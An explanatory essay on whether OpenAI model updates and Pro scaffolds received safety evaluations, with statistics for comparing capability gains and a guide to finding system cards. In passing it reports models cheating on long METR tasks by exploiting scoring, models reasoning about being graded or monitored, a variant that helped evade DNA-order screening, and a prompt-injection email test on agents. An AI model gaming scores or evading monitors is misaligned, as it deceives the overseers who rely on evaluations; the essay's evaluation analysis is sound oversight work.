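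They were watching for the problem because of an accident with an earlier model. While evaluating the safety of Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model, they used Claude Opus 4.6 to help run the tests. Opus 4.6 mistakenly ran LAB-Bench, a set of biology research tasks, on GPT-5.2 Pro instead of GPT-5.2 Thinking, which cost $6,000. GPT-5.2 Pro did strikingly well. On questions about scientific figures, it scored about 78% without tools, roughly level with Opus 4.6 with tools.

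Mahajan and a co-author wanted to check this against OpenAI's own results but found no system card for GPT-5.2 Pro. OpenAI had released the model in December 2025, about two months before Anthropic released Opus 4.6. The pair guessed that for those two months, the leading model on biology tasks that could also help an attacker had no public safety evaluations.

In March they found the same gap. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) didn't mention Pro. As far as they knew, OpenAI had released Pro without any safety evaluations, and they wrote that they would bet significant money that it hadn't privately run tests as thorough as the ones it published for Thinking. They thought it highly unlikely that Pro posed a catastrophic risk, largely because OpenAI's existing safeguards, such as its filters for weapons-related requests, would apply to it too.

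A commenter replied that Pro models seemed to use the same weights as the ordinary models, with a scaffold that collects several attempts and selects the best. Two statements by OpenAI came up in the discussion, the launch note for o3-pro and a passage about Pro in the GPT-5 card. Mahajan and the co-author hadn't known about them, and corrected the post.

OpenAI was slow to explain what a Pro model was. On its reference page *o1-pro*, it wrote only that the model "uses more compute to think harder". *OpenAI's o3-pro may be too smart for small talk*, published by The Decoder, reported that OpenAI had given no specific technical details of o3-pro, and that some observers suspected the model made several passes and then reached a kind of consensus. OpenAI was clearer in August 2025, when it described GPT-5's Pro version as the ordinary reasoning model with a setting for "parallel test time compute",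 which spends extra computation on several lines of work at once.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), published seven weeks after GPT-5.4 Pro came out, also described GPT-5.5 Pro as the same underlying model as GPT-5.5, with the same kind of setting as the earlier Pro model. Because OpenAI described the Pro models before and after GPT-5.4 Pro in nearly the same way, GPT-5.4 Pro very likely worked like them.

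| Pro version | What OpenAI said it was | Safety results OpenAI published for it |
|---|---|---|
| o3-pro, June 2025 | The same underlying model as o3 | None; it referred readers to o3's card |
| GPT-5 Pro, August 2025 | The ordinary reasoning model with a parallel setting | Biology |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, December 2025 | No system card that the forum authors could find | None that they could find |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, March 2026 | Nothing in the system card | None in the system card |
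| GPT-5.5 Pro, April 2026 | The same underlying model with a parallel setting | Biology and some cybersecurity |

### What survived the correction

The commenters accurately quoted the GPT-5 card, in which OpenAI wrote that the ordinary model's results were "strong proxies" for Pro and that it hadn't rerun "these evaluations". But that sentence is at the start of a section about harmful requests, attempts to get round safeguards, factual errors and deception. OpenAI reports the dangerous-capability tests in a different section. There it explains that it tested Pro on biology too because parallel computation can raise some scores and the ordinary model was near the High threshold in that area. OpenAI ran these tests even though it had already decided to treat the model as High with or without the parallel setting, and so didn't need Pro's scores to choose the safeguards.

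The strongest remaining part of the complaint is that OpenAI gave no results for Pro in the GPT-5.4 card and didn't explain why, even though it had accepted in August 2025 that a scaffold could matter near a threshold.

OpenAI may have had a good reason, because under its framework an existing safeguards report can make a new one unnecessary. OpenAI already treated GPT-5.4 Thinking as High in both biology and cybersecurity, so the same safeguards could cover Pro unless Pro came close to Critical. But readers had to work out this argument for themselves, and without scores for Pro they couldn't check how close it was to Critical.

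Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, had made a similar objection about o3-pro nine months earlier. He argued that the whole point of calling the document a "system card" is that the model isn't the only thing that matters. If OpenAI skipped a full assessment because the results would have been similar and its staff had other launches to prepare, Brundage wrote, "they should just say that".

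The forum authors' broader claim, that nobody had tested Pro for safety, remains unproven. The missing card showed only that OpenAI hadn't published results. The authors could accurately have said that OpenAI was selling a stronger system than the one its published safety results described. They moved towards this in the comments by suggesting that "SOTA model" (state of the art) be replaced with "SOTA system".

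### Whether a scaffold needs its own tests

OpenAI apparently relies on the argument that thorough tests of a model already cover any scaffold on top of it. Customers can also approximate Pro by asking the ordinary model the same question many times and having a model choose the best answer, so an attacker who could do this would gain little from Pro itself.

The copy would be imperfect, because OpenAI doesn't let API customers see the model's raw reasoning. The High threshold in biology also concerns novices, and a novice is more likely to pay for Pro than to build a scaffold. OpenAI warns in the GPT-5.4 card that different scaffolding could bring out abilities it didn't observe in its tests.

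How well the ordinary model's results cover Pro also depends on how OpenAI counts attempts. In its capture-the-flag tests, a model must break into a system and find a hidden piece of text. OpenAI reports these as pass@12, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of 12 attempts succeeds. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt. Its chance of solving it at least once in 12 attempts is

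1 − 0.9¹² ≈ 72%

A scaffold that makes 12 such attempts and picks one can't score above 72%, so the published score already includes any improvement it could bring. For three of the four biology tests in the GPT-5.4 card, however, OpenAI reports pass@1, the success rate of a single attempt. By that measure, the same model would score 10%, while a scaffold that could always recognise a correct answer would still reach 72%. A real scaffold would gain less, since recognising a correct answer about a failed laboratory procedure is much harder than recognising the hidden text, but Pro could still do better than these scores.

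According to the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI tested general knowledge of biochemistry to see whether the new model had improved enough to deserve a closer look.

| System | Biochemistry score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 30.97% |
| GPT-5.5 | 32.32% |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 39.26% |

The new model added 1.35 percentage points, and the Pro setting added another 6.94, about five times as much. If GPT-5.5 had a fully retrained base model, as The Next Web reported, the Pro scaffold made much more difference on this test than the new base did. Even Pro's gain was far below the 30% jump at which OpenAI had decided in advance to investigate further. The questions measure general understanding, which OpenAI considers correlated with biological risk but not a direct contribution to it.

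On a test of obscure laboratory knowledge, GPT-5.5 scored below the experts' consensus score of 80% when OpenAI didn't count refusals as successes. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 81.67%. OpenAI doesn't explain how it counted Pro's refusals, so the two scores may not be strictly comparable.

This weakens the assumption that an ordinary model's results are always close enough, though it doesn't show how GPT-5.4 Pro would have scored. OpenAI seems to agree, since it wrote that it tests Pro separately where the setting "could materially impact the relevant risks". It said it didn't run the capture-the-flag tests on GPT-5.5 Pro because GPT-5.5 had already saturated them, scoring too high for the tests to measure further improvement.

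Mowshowitz had asked for more in *GPT-5s Are Alive*, written after the GPT-5 launch, arguing that OpenAI should run its dangerous-capability tests only on Pro, except where the test involves time pressure. The practical advantage is that if the strongest system on sale is below a threshold, the weaker versions almost certainly are too. But testing Pro would probably cost more, judging by the LAB-Bench accident. OpenAI's selective approach is a reasonable compromise as long as it explains which tests it left out and why.

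### GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and a change in training

The name GPT-5.1-Codex-Max suggests a more powerful setting of GPT-5.1-Codex, as "Pro" does for other models. Codex-Max and GPT-5.1-Codex also cost the same. In its November 2025 launch note, OpenAI described Codex-Max as faster, more capable and built for long projects, but didn't mention new training.

OpenAI was more open in its *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025). It wrote that the model was "built on an update to our foundational reasoning model", which it had trained on tasks in areas such as software engineering, mathematics, medicine and computer use. Codex-Max was also the first model OpenAI had trained to work across several context windows, using a process called compaction, and it can work on a single task over millions of tokens. These claims about training are specific, and OpenAI made them even though it might have preferred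 to stress continuity, so they are strong evidence of new weights.

"Foundational reasoning model" isn't a standard term and could refer to a model that had already been through post-training, so it doesn't establish that OpenAI trained a new base model. If The Next Web is right about GPT-5.5, OpenAI most likely gave an existing base model more training.

OpenAI assessed Codex-Max separately under its Preparedness Framework and reported a conclusion for each risk category. It treated the model as High in biology and judged it below High in cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, though it considered Codex-Max its most capable deployed model in cybersecurity. Codex-Max scored 77% on the test of obscure laboratory knowledge, the highest of the models OpenAI compared. OpenAI also included outside evaluations by Irregular, METR and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception and sabotage.

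One sentence in the card was enough to show that Codex-Max was more than a new scaffold on an old model. An outsider who judged by the name, the price and the launch note could easily have missed this.

### Explaining why old results still apply

Companies sometimes explain in a system card why they didn't repeat every test. In January 2025, OpenAI had two versions of o3-mini, a near-final checkpoint and the final model it launched. It described the difference as "small incremental post training improvements" on the same base model. It reused expert testers' conclusions about the checkpoint, along with two persuasion results that depended on human participants, and ran all the other evaluations on the final model.

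This explanation is useful because readers can see what changed and which results OpenAI carried over. They still have to trust OpenAI that the improvements were small, but the decision is easier to defend because the evaluations it ran on the final model could have revealed an unexpectedly large gain.

OpenAI gave a much longer explanation for GPT-5.4 mini, a smaller model it released in March 2026. Twelve days after publishing the GPT-5.4 Thinking card, OpenAI added an appendix arguing that the mini model was below High in biology. It first reconsidered GPT-5, which it had treated as High as a precaution. In a randomized trial of novices attempting virology work in a real laboratory, 5.2% of those who could use AI models completed the main set of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet. OpenAI concluded that GPT-5 had not reached High, and argued that GPT-5.4 mini hadn't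 either because it was "closely comparable" to GPT-5.

How GPT-5.4 mini compares with GPT-5 depends on how refusals are counted. The mini model scored lower on three of four automated biology tests, but it sometimes refused to answer, while the version of GPT-5 that OpenAI tested was largely free of safety restrictions. When OpenAI counted the refusals as successes, the mini model scored higher on three of the four. OpenAI decided that these tests were weaker evidence than the trial, but the trial's result was also uncertain. Its pooled estimate was that AI access made novices about 1.4 times as successful, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

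OpenAI had an interest in this conclusion because a model below High needs fewer safeguards. But it also published the figures that count against the conclusion, so a reader who weighs them differently can identify exactly where they disagree. OpenAI added nothing about GPT-5.4 Pro to the same appendix, where it could have explained why Pro needed no separate results.

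## Measuring how much more capable the updated model is

Companies that disclose new training rarely say how much more capable it made the model, although many of the reassessment triggers depend on the size of that gain. Outsiders can compare public test scores and run many of the tests themselves.

### Separating a gain from luck

Suppose the old version of a model answers 70% of 500 questions correctly and the new version answers 74%. The questions are only a sample of those the testers could have asked, and a different 500 would have given slightly different scores. The standard error measures how far a score typically moves for this reason. On a test with right and wrong answers it is

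SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the share of correct answers and n is the number of questions. Here it is about 2 percentage points for each version. The standard error of the gap combines the two:

SE of gap = √(SE_old² + SE_new²) = √(2.05² + 1.96²) ≈ 2.8 points

The 4-point gap is therefore about 1.4 standard errors. If the two versions were equally good, chance would produce a gap this large about 16% of the time.

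The comparison becomes much sharper if the tester knows which questions each version got right, as Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, explains. Both versions tend to find the same questions easy, so much of the luck in choosing the questions affects them equally and cancels out. If the new version gets b questions right that the old one got wrong, and c questions wrong that the old one got right, then

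gap = (b − c) / n

SE of gap = √(((b + c) / n − gap²) / n)

If the updated model correctly answers 40 questions that the old model got wrong, and gets 20 wrong that the old model answered correctly, the gap is still 4 points, but its standard error falls to 1.5 points. The gap is then about 2.6 standard errors, and a gap at least that large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time.

Even comparing the two versions question by question doesn't always show that a gain is real. If 100 answers were newly right and 80 newly wrong, the net gain would still be 20, but the versions would disagree so often that the gain could easily be luck.

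| What the tester knows | SE of gap | Gap in standard errors | 95% range for the true gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the totals | 2.8 points | 1.4 | −1.6 to 9.6 points |
| 40 newly right, 20 newly wrong | 1.5 points | 2.6 | 1.0 to 7.0 points |
| 100 newly right, 80 newly wrong | 2.7 points | 1.5 | −1.2 to 9.2 points |

Even in the second row, the tester can be fairly confident that the model improved, but not that it improved by much. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so halving it takes four times as many questions.

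Developers usually publish only total scores. An outsider who wants question-level results normally has to run both versions while the old one is still available. Comparing the two sets of results statistically is easier than obtaining them. *evalci* (2026) presents a free software library for such comparisons and notes that every method in it is decades old.

### Repeated answers, related questions and small tests

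The randomness in a model's answers adds noise of its own, which testers can reduce by asking each question several times and averaging the results. In Miller's notation, simplified slightly, the variance (the square of the standard error) of a score is

variance = (V_questions + V_answers / K) / n

where V_questions is the variation in how hard the questions are for the model, V_answers is the average variation between answers to one question, and K is the number of answers per question. In an example where Miller spreads the difficulty evenly, asking each question twice cuts the variance by a third and asking four times cuts it by half. No number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds. Repeats should help more when comparing two similar versions on the same questions, because the differences in difficulty largely cancel and most of the remaining noise comes from the answers.

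Many tests also contain groups of related questions, which give less information than the same number of unrelated ones. For example, the 2,500 questions in the maths test MGSM are 250 problems translated into ten languages. When Miller allowed for this, the standard error for an Anthropic model rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points. On DROP, which asks many questions about each passage of text, the standard error tripled. If grouping raised the standard error in the 500-question example as much as it did on MGSM, the gap would fall from 2.6 standard errors to 1.4.

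Published margins of error often omit some sources of error. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical testing software reports standard errors 40% to 60% too small, which means the true errors would be 1.7 to 2.5 times as large. The same paper also compares two sets of answers from one unchanged model, a check that outsiders can copy. If a method repeatedly finds a clear gain between those two sets, it can't be trusted to compare two versions of a model.

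Tests of long tasks are especially noisy because each attempt is expensive, so testers make few. The AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests advanced models, tried two checkpoints of Anthropic's Claude Mythos on a simulated company network. The newer one completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts and the earlier one in 3 of 10, according to Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. That difference could easily be chance, since shuffling the 20 results at random into two groups of ten would produce a gap of three or more 37% of the time. The newer checkpoint also beat a second network in 3 of 10 attempts, which is better evidence of improvement because no earlier model had beaten that network.

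### Errors that more questions don't reduce

A gap in scores can be too large to be luck and still have nothing to do with the weights. The two versions may have run with different tools, test software, or amounts of thinking time. Thinking time alone changed o3's score on ARC Prize's puzzles by 12 points. When METR moved to new test software and a larger set of tasks in January 2026, its estimates for 14 existing models changed, though mostly within the old margins of error.

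OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, part of the model's launch in early September 2026, reports a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a newer set of ARC Prize's puzzles. MindStudio, a software company, points out that this result used an adapter that preserves the model's reasoning between steps, while OpenAI's chart compares it with older models tested under less favourable conditions. The result may fairly represent what customers get, since a product could preserve reasoning in the same way. But an outsider can't tell from the chart how much of the improvement came from the model.

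Saturated tests can cause the opposite error by hiding a real gain. GPT-6 Astra also scored 98% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a mathematics test, and 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test. Its successor could gain at most 2 points on the first and none on the second, no matter how much more capable it was.

Benchmark questions that leak into training data can make an update look more capable than it is. If testers published a benchmark in March, a model with a January cutoff can't have trained on the answers, but an updated version with a June cutoff might have. A gain that appears on published questions but not on unpublished ones probably comes from a leak. This matters most for the updates outsiders already suspect, since a later cutoff is one reason to suspect new training.

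The developer also chooses which results to publish. If a company runs 20 independent tests on an update that has not improved, it has about a 40% chance of finding at least one gain that is statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and it can put that result in the launch post. An outsider should give more weight to tests that the company also reported for the previous version, and to sets of tests that somebody else chose.

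### Turning points into months

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index is such a collection. It combines scores from dozens of benchmarks into one scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet stands at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI calculated in September 2026 that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. A gain on the index therefore converts into months of ordinary progress as

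months = 12 × gain / 14

GPT-6 Astra and its update are a useful example because several groups have tested both. Epoch's newsletter of 11 November 2026 gave GPT-6 Astra 169 points and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a record 174. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra the following week, and Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* places it at the top of Epoch's index alongside Fable 5.2. The update therefore gained about 5 points, or 4.3 months of progress, in about two and a half months.

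The margin of error is wide. Epoch's September data predate GPT-6 Astra, but the 90% intervals for the strongest models then were about 3 points either way. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, scored 161.1, with an interval of 158.7 to 164.4. If the same margin applies to both Astra models and their errors are independent, the gain is 5 points plus or minus 4.2, equivalent to between about three weeks and eight months of progress. The true range is probably narrower, because some errors in the scale affect both models alike.

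Both scores also have to come from the same edition of the index, because mixing scores from different dates can change the result. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gives GPT-6 Astra 166 points on the same index. Epoch had presumably added or updated test results by November. Subtracting that 166 from the later 174 would give 8 points, or almost seven months.

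The number of months a 5-point gain represents also depends on the assumed pace of progress. At the 6 points a year that Epoch found for models without reasoning, it would represent ten months. If the frontier has recently been moving faster than 14 points a year, it would represent less than 4.3 months. Epoch's September trend line gives some reason to suspect this faster pace, since it projected a score of about 168 for the next record-setting model in mid-November, with 174 at the top of its 90% range.

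The central estimate of 4.3 months is above the three-month trigger that Google DeepMind once used and below Anthropic's old six-month trigger, and the range includes both. Neither rule applied to OpenAI. Google DeepMind and Anthropic also seem to have meant months of work on the model rather than months' worth of improvement. By that count, GPT-6.2 Astra would not have reached either trigger.

Google DeepMind's current wording, "material increases in performance", includes no numerical threshold. One way to judge whether 5 points is material is to compare it with earlier updates. The table uses Epoch's September data for every row except the last.

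| Change | Gain on the index | Months of trend |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 | −0.4 | −0.3 |
| GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 | 3.7 | 3.2 |
| GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | 2.2 | 1.9 |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.4 Pro (a scaffold) | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.5 Pro (a scaffold) | 3.0 | 2.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra | about 5 | 4.3 |

By this standard, the step to GPT-6.2 Astra was large, despite the modest change in its name. It very likely counts as a material increase in general performance, but that is only the first part of Google DeepMind's two-part test. The size of the gain may not matter under OpenAI's own policy, because version 2 of its Preparedness Framework covers every frontier model it plans to release, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* calls the larger model "our new frontier model".

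The table also shows that the kind of training is a poor predictor of the size of the gain. GPT-5.5, which reportedly had a new base model, gained less than GPT-5.2, which probably didn't. The Pro scaffolds added about as much as a new version did. No update between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.6 Sol gained more than 3.2 points, but together they gained 7.8, or more than six months of progress.

A second index supports the finding that GPT-6.2 Astra improved. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that the model also rose 5 points on Artificial Analysis' own scale. The two 5-point gains match only by coincidence, because the scales use different units. The model was also 20% cheaper.

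### Time horizons

METR uses a unit that is easier to picture. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that it completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months on METR's largely software tasks. Since progress on this measure multiplies, the conversion uses the ratio of the two horizons:

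months = 3.6 × log₂(new horizon / old horizon)

A doubling is worth 3.6 months and a 50% rise is worth 2.1.

Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of about five hours. Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had one of about 12 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). That is 2.4 times as long, which corresponds to about 4.5 months of progress. Epoch's index gives a similar estimate of 4.3 months, based on a gain of 5 points.

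The agreement is partly luck. METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the model completed nearly all of the tasks and few were long enough to challenge it. Even if the five-hour estimate for the older model were exactly right, the gain could be from about ten days to 13 months of progress.

The doubling time also depends on the period measured. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR's data since 2023 give a doubling every 129 days, so the same gain equals 5.4 months of progress. At the 2019 to 2025 pace of a little less than two doublings a year, it would equal more than seven and a half months. An outsider who quotes a number of months should therefore give the doubling time as well.

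Errors in the horizons affect the calculated gain only if they change the ratio between the two versions' horizons. In a November reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that uncertainty about how long the tasks take people could shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If both versions' horizons shift by the same factor, the ratio stays the same, but an error that affects mainly the stronger model changes it. METR estimates that noisy task lengths may inflate the horizons of the most capable models it tests, and that a correction could lower them by about 30%. If only the new version's horizon fell by that much, the calculated gain would shrink by almost two months.

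Cheating can also inflate a model's scores. Metavert reports that when METR reviewed tasks longer than eight hours, it judged at least 16% of the apparent successes illegitimate. An update that makes a model better at exploiting the scoring could therefore look like an improvement in its ability to do the tasks.

The same ratio between two time horizons does not always mean the same improvement. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although the formula gives 12 months for both. This is mainly a problem for older or smaller models, since the strongest now have horizons of many hours.

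### Why general scores can miss a dangerous gain

The frameworks cover a few dangerous abilities, and an update can improve these much more than its general score suggests. By Lee's figures, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 162 on Epoch's index and GPT-6 Astra scored 166, a gain equal to 3.4 months of ordinary progress. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found a much bigger change in cybersecurity. Average success rose from 27% to 59% on a set of long attack scenarios. It also rose on a set of challenges involving real software and hardware, from 14% to 63% at the easy level and from 17% to 39% at the hard level, though neither model solved any at the highest level.

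In the previous update, GPT-5.6 Sol beat GPT-5.5 by 2.4 points on Epoch's index but by only about 3 percentage points on what appears to be the same set of long scenarios. The gain in this dangerous ability grew about tenfold from that update to the next, while the general gain less than doubled.

The UK government's AI Security Institute found an even larger jump in capability. Its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a test on a simulated company network in which the institute had not deliberately left a way in. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-6 Astra succeeded 11 times before an unrelated technical problem stopped its last attempt. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The result doesn't show that the models could break into a well-defended company, because the network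 had no active defenders and a setup error gave the attacker a head start, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes. Still, a 4-point rise in a general index would not have led anyone to expect a change from failing every attempt to succeeding in every completed one.

One reason for such jumps is that a long task fails if any essential step fails. Suppose an attack has 32 steps and the model can't retry any of them. If it completes each step 90% of the time, it completes the whole attack with a probability of

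0.90³² ≈ 3%

Suppose an attack has 32 steps, all of which must succeed, and a model has the same independent chance of success at each one. If that chance is 90%, the model has about a 3% probability of completing the attack. At 97% per step, the probability is 38%, and at 99% it is 72%. A benchmark of short questions would show gains of only 7 points and then 2. These numbers are only illustrative, because real models can often retry failed steps.

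Averaging also hides jumps. In a simple average of 37 tests, a 32-point gain on one test raises the result by less than a point. Epoch's index is more sophisticated than an average, but it still reduces a model's strengths and weaknesses to one number. When Lee calculated separate scores, GPT-6 Astra had 170 for mathematics and 164 for software engineering, a difference equal to about five months of progress at the general rate.

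Little published research appears to test directly how well general benchmarks predict scores on dangerous-capability tests. The comparisons above suggest that outsiders should look for the ordinary test that most resembles the dangerous task. In Terminal-Bench 4.0, for example, a model carries out long jobs by typing commands into a computer. According to MindStudio, GPT-6 Astra scored about 58% on it, compared with 37% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That gap would have been a better warning of the gain in cybersecurity than the general index was.

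The same evidence is a reason for companies not to rely on general scores when deciding whether to run a full assessment. Google DeepMind's framework permits a light-touch evaluation with no dangerous-capability tests, and such an evaluation could easily have missed a gain like GPT-6 Astra's.

However, the UK test can't measure how much capability the later update added, because GPT-6 Astra was already beating the network every time. Eleven successes in eleven attempts are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 76%, and twelve in twelve with a rate as low as about 78%. GPT-6.2 Astra may be considerably better at such attacks or no better at all. Finding out would require a harder network or a comparison of time and cost.

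### What outsiders can test after release

An outsider can afford to run general tests. GPT-6.2 Astra costs $40 per million output tokens, and GPT-6 Astra cost $50. Asking each model 500 questions four times, at 10,000 tokens per answer, would cost about $1,800, plus a little for the input. Short multiple-choice questions need far fewer tokens, but scaffolds and long tasks can be much more expensive. The accidental run of LAB-Bench on GPT-5.2 Pro, for example, cost $6,000. GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest success on the UK network used an estimated $50 of computation, so twelve attempts would cost at least $600 at that rate. The tester would also have to build a realistic network first.

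Independent groups sometimes evaluate a new model quickly. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa et al., 2026) tested GPT-6.2 Astra on 206 tasks in 11 fields, including cybersecurity and biology, within about ten days of its release. The model came first overall but did badly at software engineering. The results are useful for understanding its general strengths, but the test is small for judging a single dangerous field. If the tasks are spread evenly and scored as pass or fail, each field has about 19, and a gain of up to 30 percentage points in one field could be luck unless the question-level results show otherwise.

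The greater difficulty is that the public version of a model may refuse dangerous tasks it could do. The AI Security Institute tested the models with their cybersecurity safeguards switched off, which ordinary customers can't do. OpenAI reports that in its tests GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests for prohibited cybersecurity help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. An updated model can therefore be more capable and also refuse more often, and the refusals can hide the added capability from people outside the company.

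Suppose the old version could solve 30% of a set of dangerous tasks if it never refused, but it refuses 20% of the tasks at random, so it scores 24%. The new version could solve 60% but refuses 70% at random, so its score falls to 18% even though its ability has doubled.

Testers can avoid the worst of this problem by reporting refusals separately. If they count every refusal as a failure, the new version scores 18%, and if they count every refusal as a success, it scores 88%. The true figure lies between the two, but that range is too wide to be much help. Scoring only the tasks that the model attempts gives the right answer here, 60%, but only because the invented model refuses at random. Real models are more likely to refuse the most dangerous tasks, which are the ones testers most want to know about.

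The tester's account can also affect the result. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a broader range of requests from users flagged as potentially high-risk, including requests with both harmless and harmful uses. Someone who sends hundreds of questions about hacking may well be flagged partway through. The model would then refuse more of the later questions, and an outsider who tested the old version first could mistake the extra refusals for a loss of ability in the new one.

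## Finding out whether an assessment was done

Outsiders can't measure most dangerous abilities well, so they need to find out what the developer and its invited testers measured. These results can be hard to find because developers sometimes publish them under another model's name, weeks after the release, or not at all.

### Where to search

Before searching, an outsider should write down the exact version, the service it runs on and the day it came out, because a document about one version may not apply to another with the same name. These are the places to check, roughly in order:

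1. The developer's collection of system cards, for a card or addendum that names the update.
2. The cards of older or larger models in the same family, including their appendices and change logs.
3. Later cards, where the updated model may appear as a comparison.
4. Periodic risk reports, such as Anthropic's, and the transparency reports that California requires.
5. The websites of outside evaluators.
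6. Archived copies of any of these pages, in case the developer has edited them.

For OpenAI models, the first place to look is the company's *Deployment safety* hub, which lists its system cards and addenda. Their titles don't always begin with the model's name. OpenAI launched GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October 2026 (Wheatley, 2026) with a post, *Introducing GPT-6.1 Terra*, that includes a section on safety. It published the model's safety document the same day, but as *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (OpenAI, 2026), so someone looking for a "GPT-6.1 Terra system card" could miss it.

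Appendices are easier to overlook because a developer can add them to a document that the outsider has already read. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September 2026, as Franzen (2026) reported in *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models*. It added their test results as an appendix to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which it had first published on 3 September for a stronger model. The card's change log records the addition.

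That appendix contains a substantial assessment. OpenAI sets an indicative threshold for each biology test, often based on how well human experts do. It counts a score above that threshold as evidence that the model has reached a capability threshold. Sol and Luna each exceeded the indicative threshold on two of the four tests for the High level. OpenAI also tested both models in cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. It didn't run the biology tests for the higher Critical level on Luna, explaining that Luna had scored below the older GPT-5.6 Sol on every test for High.

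A week later OpenAI added another appendix to the same card for dots, its always-on personal agents. Dots run on GPT-6 Astra, so OpenAI relied on Astra's existing results for the model and tested what the new product might change. In one test it sent the agents 50,000 simulated emails, about a third of them malicious, and recorded no successful attacks. Readers had looked for a comparable explanation of GPT-5.4 Pro and found none.

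A model can change again within weeks, so finding one document isn't always enough. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), published on 7 October, covers an October update to both models. The hub also lists a separate addendum for an update to Luna on 29 October. Someone who read the September appendix in November as a description of the current Luna could have been two updates behind.

Legally required documents may be in less obvious places. The EU requires developers to publish a summary of a general-purpose model's training data, and the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) in Dublin grades these summaries. According to AIAL's *GPT-5.6 Luna*, OpenAI linked its summary for that model from a help page, and there seemed to be no equivalent for GPT-5.6 Sol or Terra. A training data summary isn't a safety assessment, but this example is a good reason to search a company's help and legal pages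 as well as its safety hub.

### What evaluators publish themselves

Outside evaluators sometimes publish their own accounts of tests they ran before a release. *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (SecureBio, 2026) gives an unusually full timeline. SecureBio, which studies biological risks, got access to the model on 26 October and sent OpenAI its first findings on 30 October. It delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the release, and published a summary on 2 December. An outsider who checked SecureBio's newsletter in the two weeks after the release would have found no mention of the completed assessment.

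The summary also shows that the tests led to a change in the model. SecureBio asked the model to help evade the screening that DNA manufacturers use to catch dangerous orders. An early variant, tested with OpenAI's separate biological filters switched off, refused only 2.1% of these requests, although earlier pre-release models had refused all of them. Variants with all their production safeguards refused throughout. After SecureBio reported the result, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request. This exchange is better evidence than a table of scores that the assessment was more than a formality.

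SecureBio found no distinct jump in GPT-6.2 Astra's biological ability. The model scored about 61% on a test of practical virology, roughly three percentage points more than GPT-6 Astra, but did worse than earlier models on some other tests. OpenAI also published its own results for biology, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement in the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which came out on the day of the release. When a developer publishes nothing, a report like SecureBio's may be the only public sign that anyone tested the model.

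Outside evaluators need the developer's cooperation to test a model before its release, and they usually cover only one or two kinds of risk. A report from a biology specialist is no evidence that anyone tested the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks.

### Pages that change after publication

Developers edit system cards, which can change what an outsider finds. OpenAI lists six changes to the GPT-6 Astra card in its first four weeks. On 9 September it removed a chart comparing how often models reasoned about being graded or monitored, which it thought was causing confusion. On 22 September it corrected the model's scores on a set of health questions because it had configured the earlier test wrongly. A reader who opened the card in October could learn about the removed chart from the change log, but would need an archived copy to see it.

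Public web archives keep copies of many such pages, and some services automatically watch for changes, though these services can raise false alarms. In September, ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks edits to companies' policies, reported that OpenAI had removed several system cards from the list on its Safety Standards page. Four entries were gone, including the card for o3 and o4-mini, but OpenAI had also added a "Load more" button at the end of the list, so it had most likely only shortened what visitors saw first. In July, ConductAtlas had flagged a change to the page for the GPT-5.5 card that replaced some links to featured articles but left the safety content unchanged.

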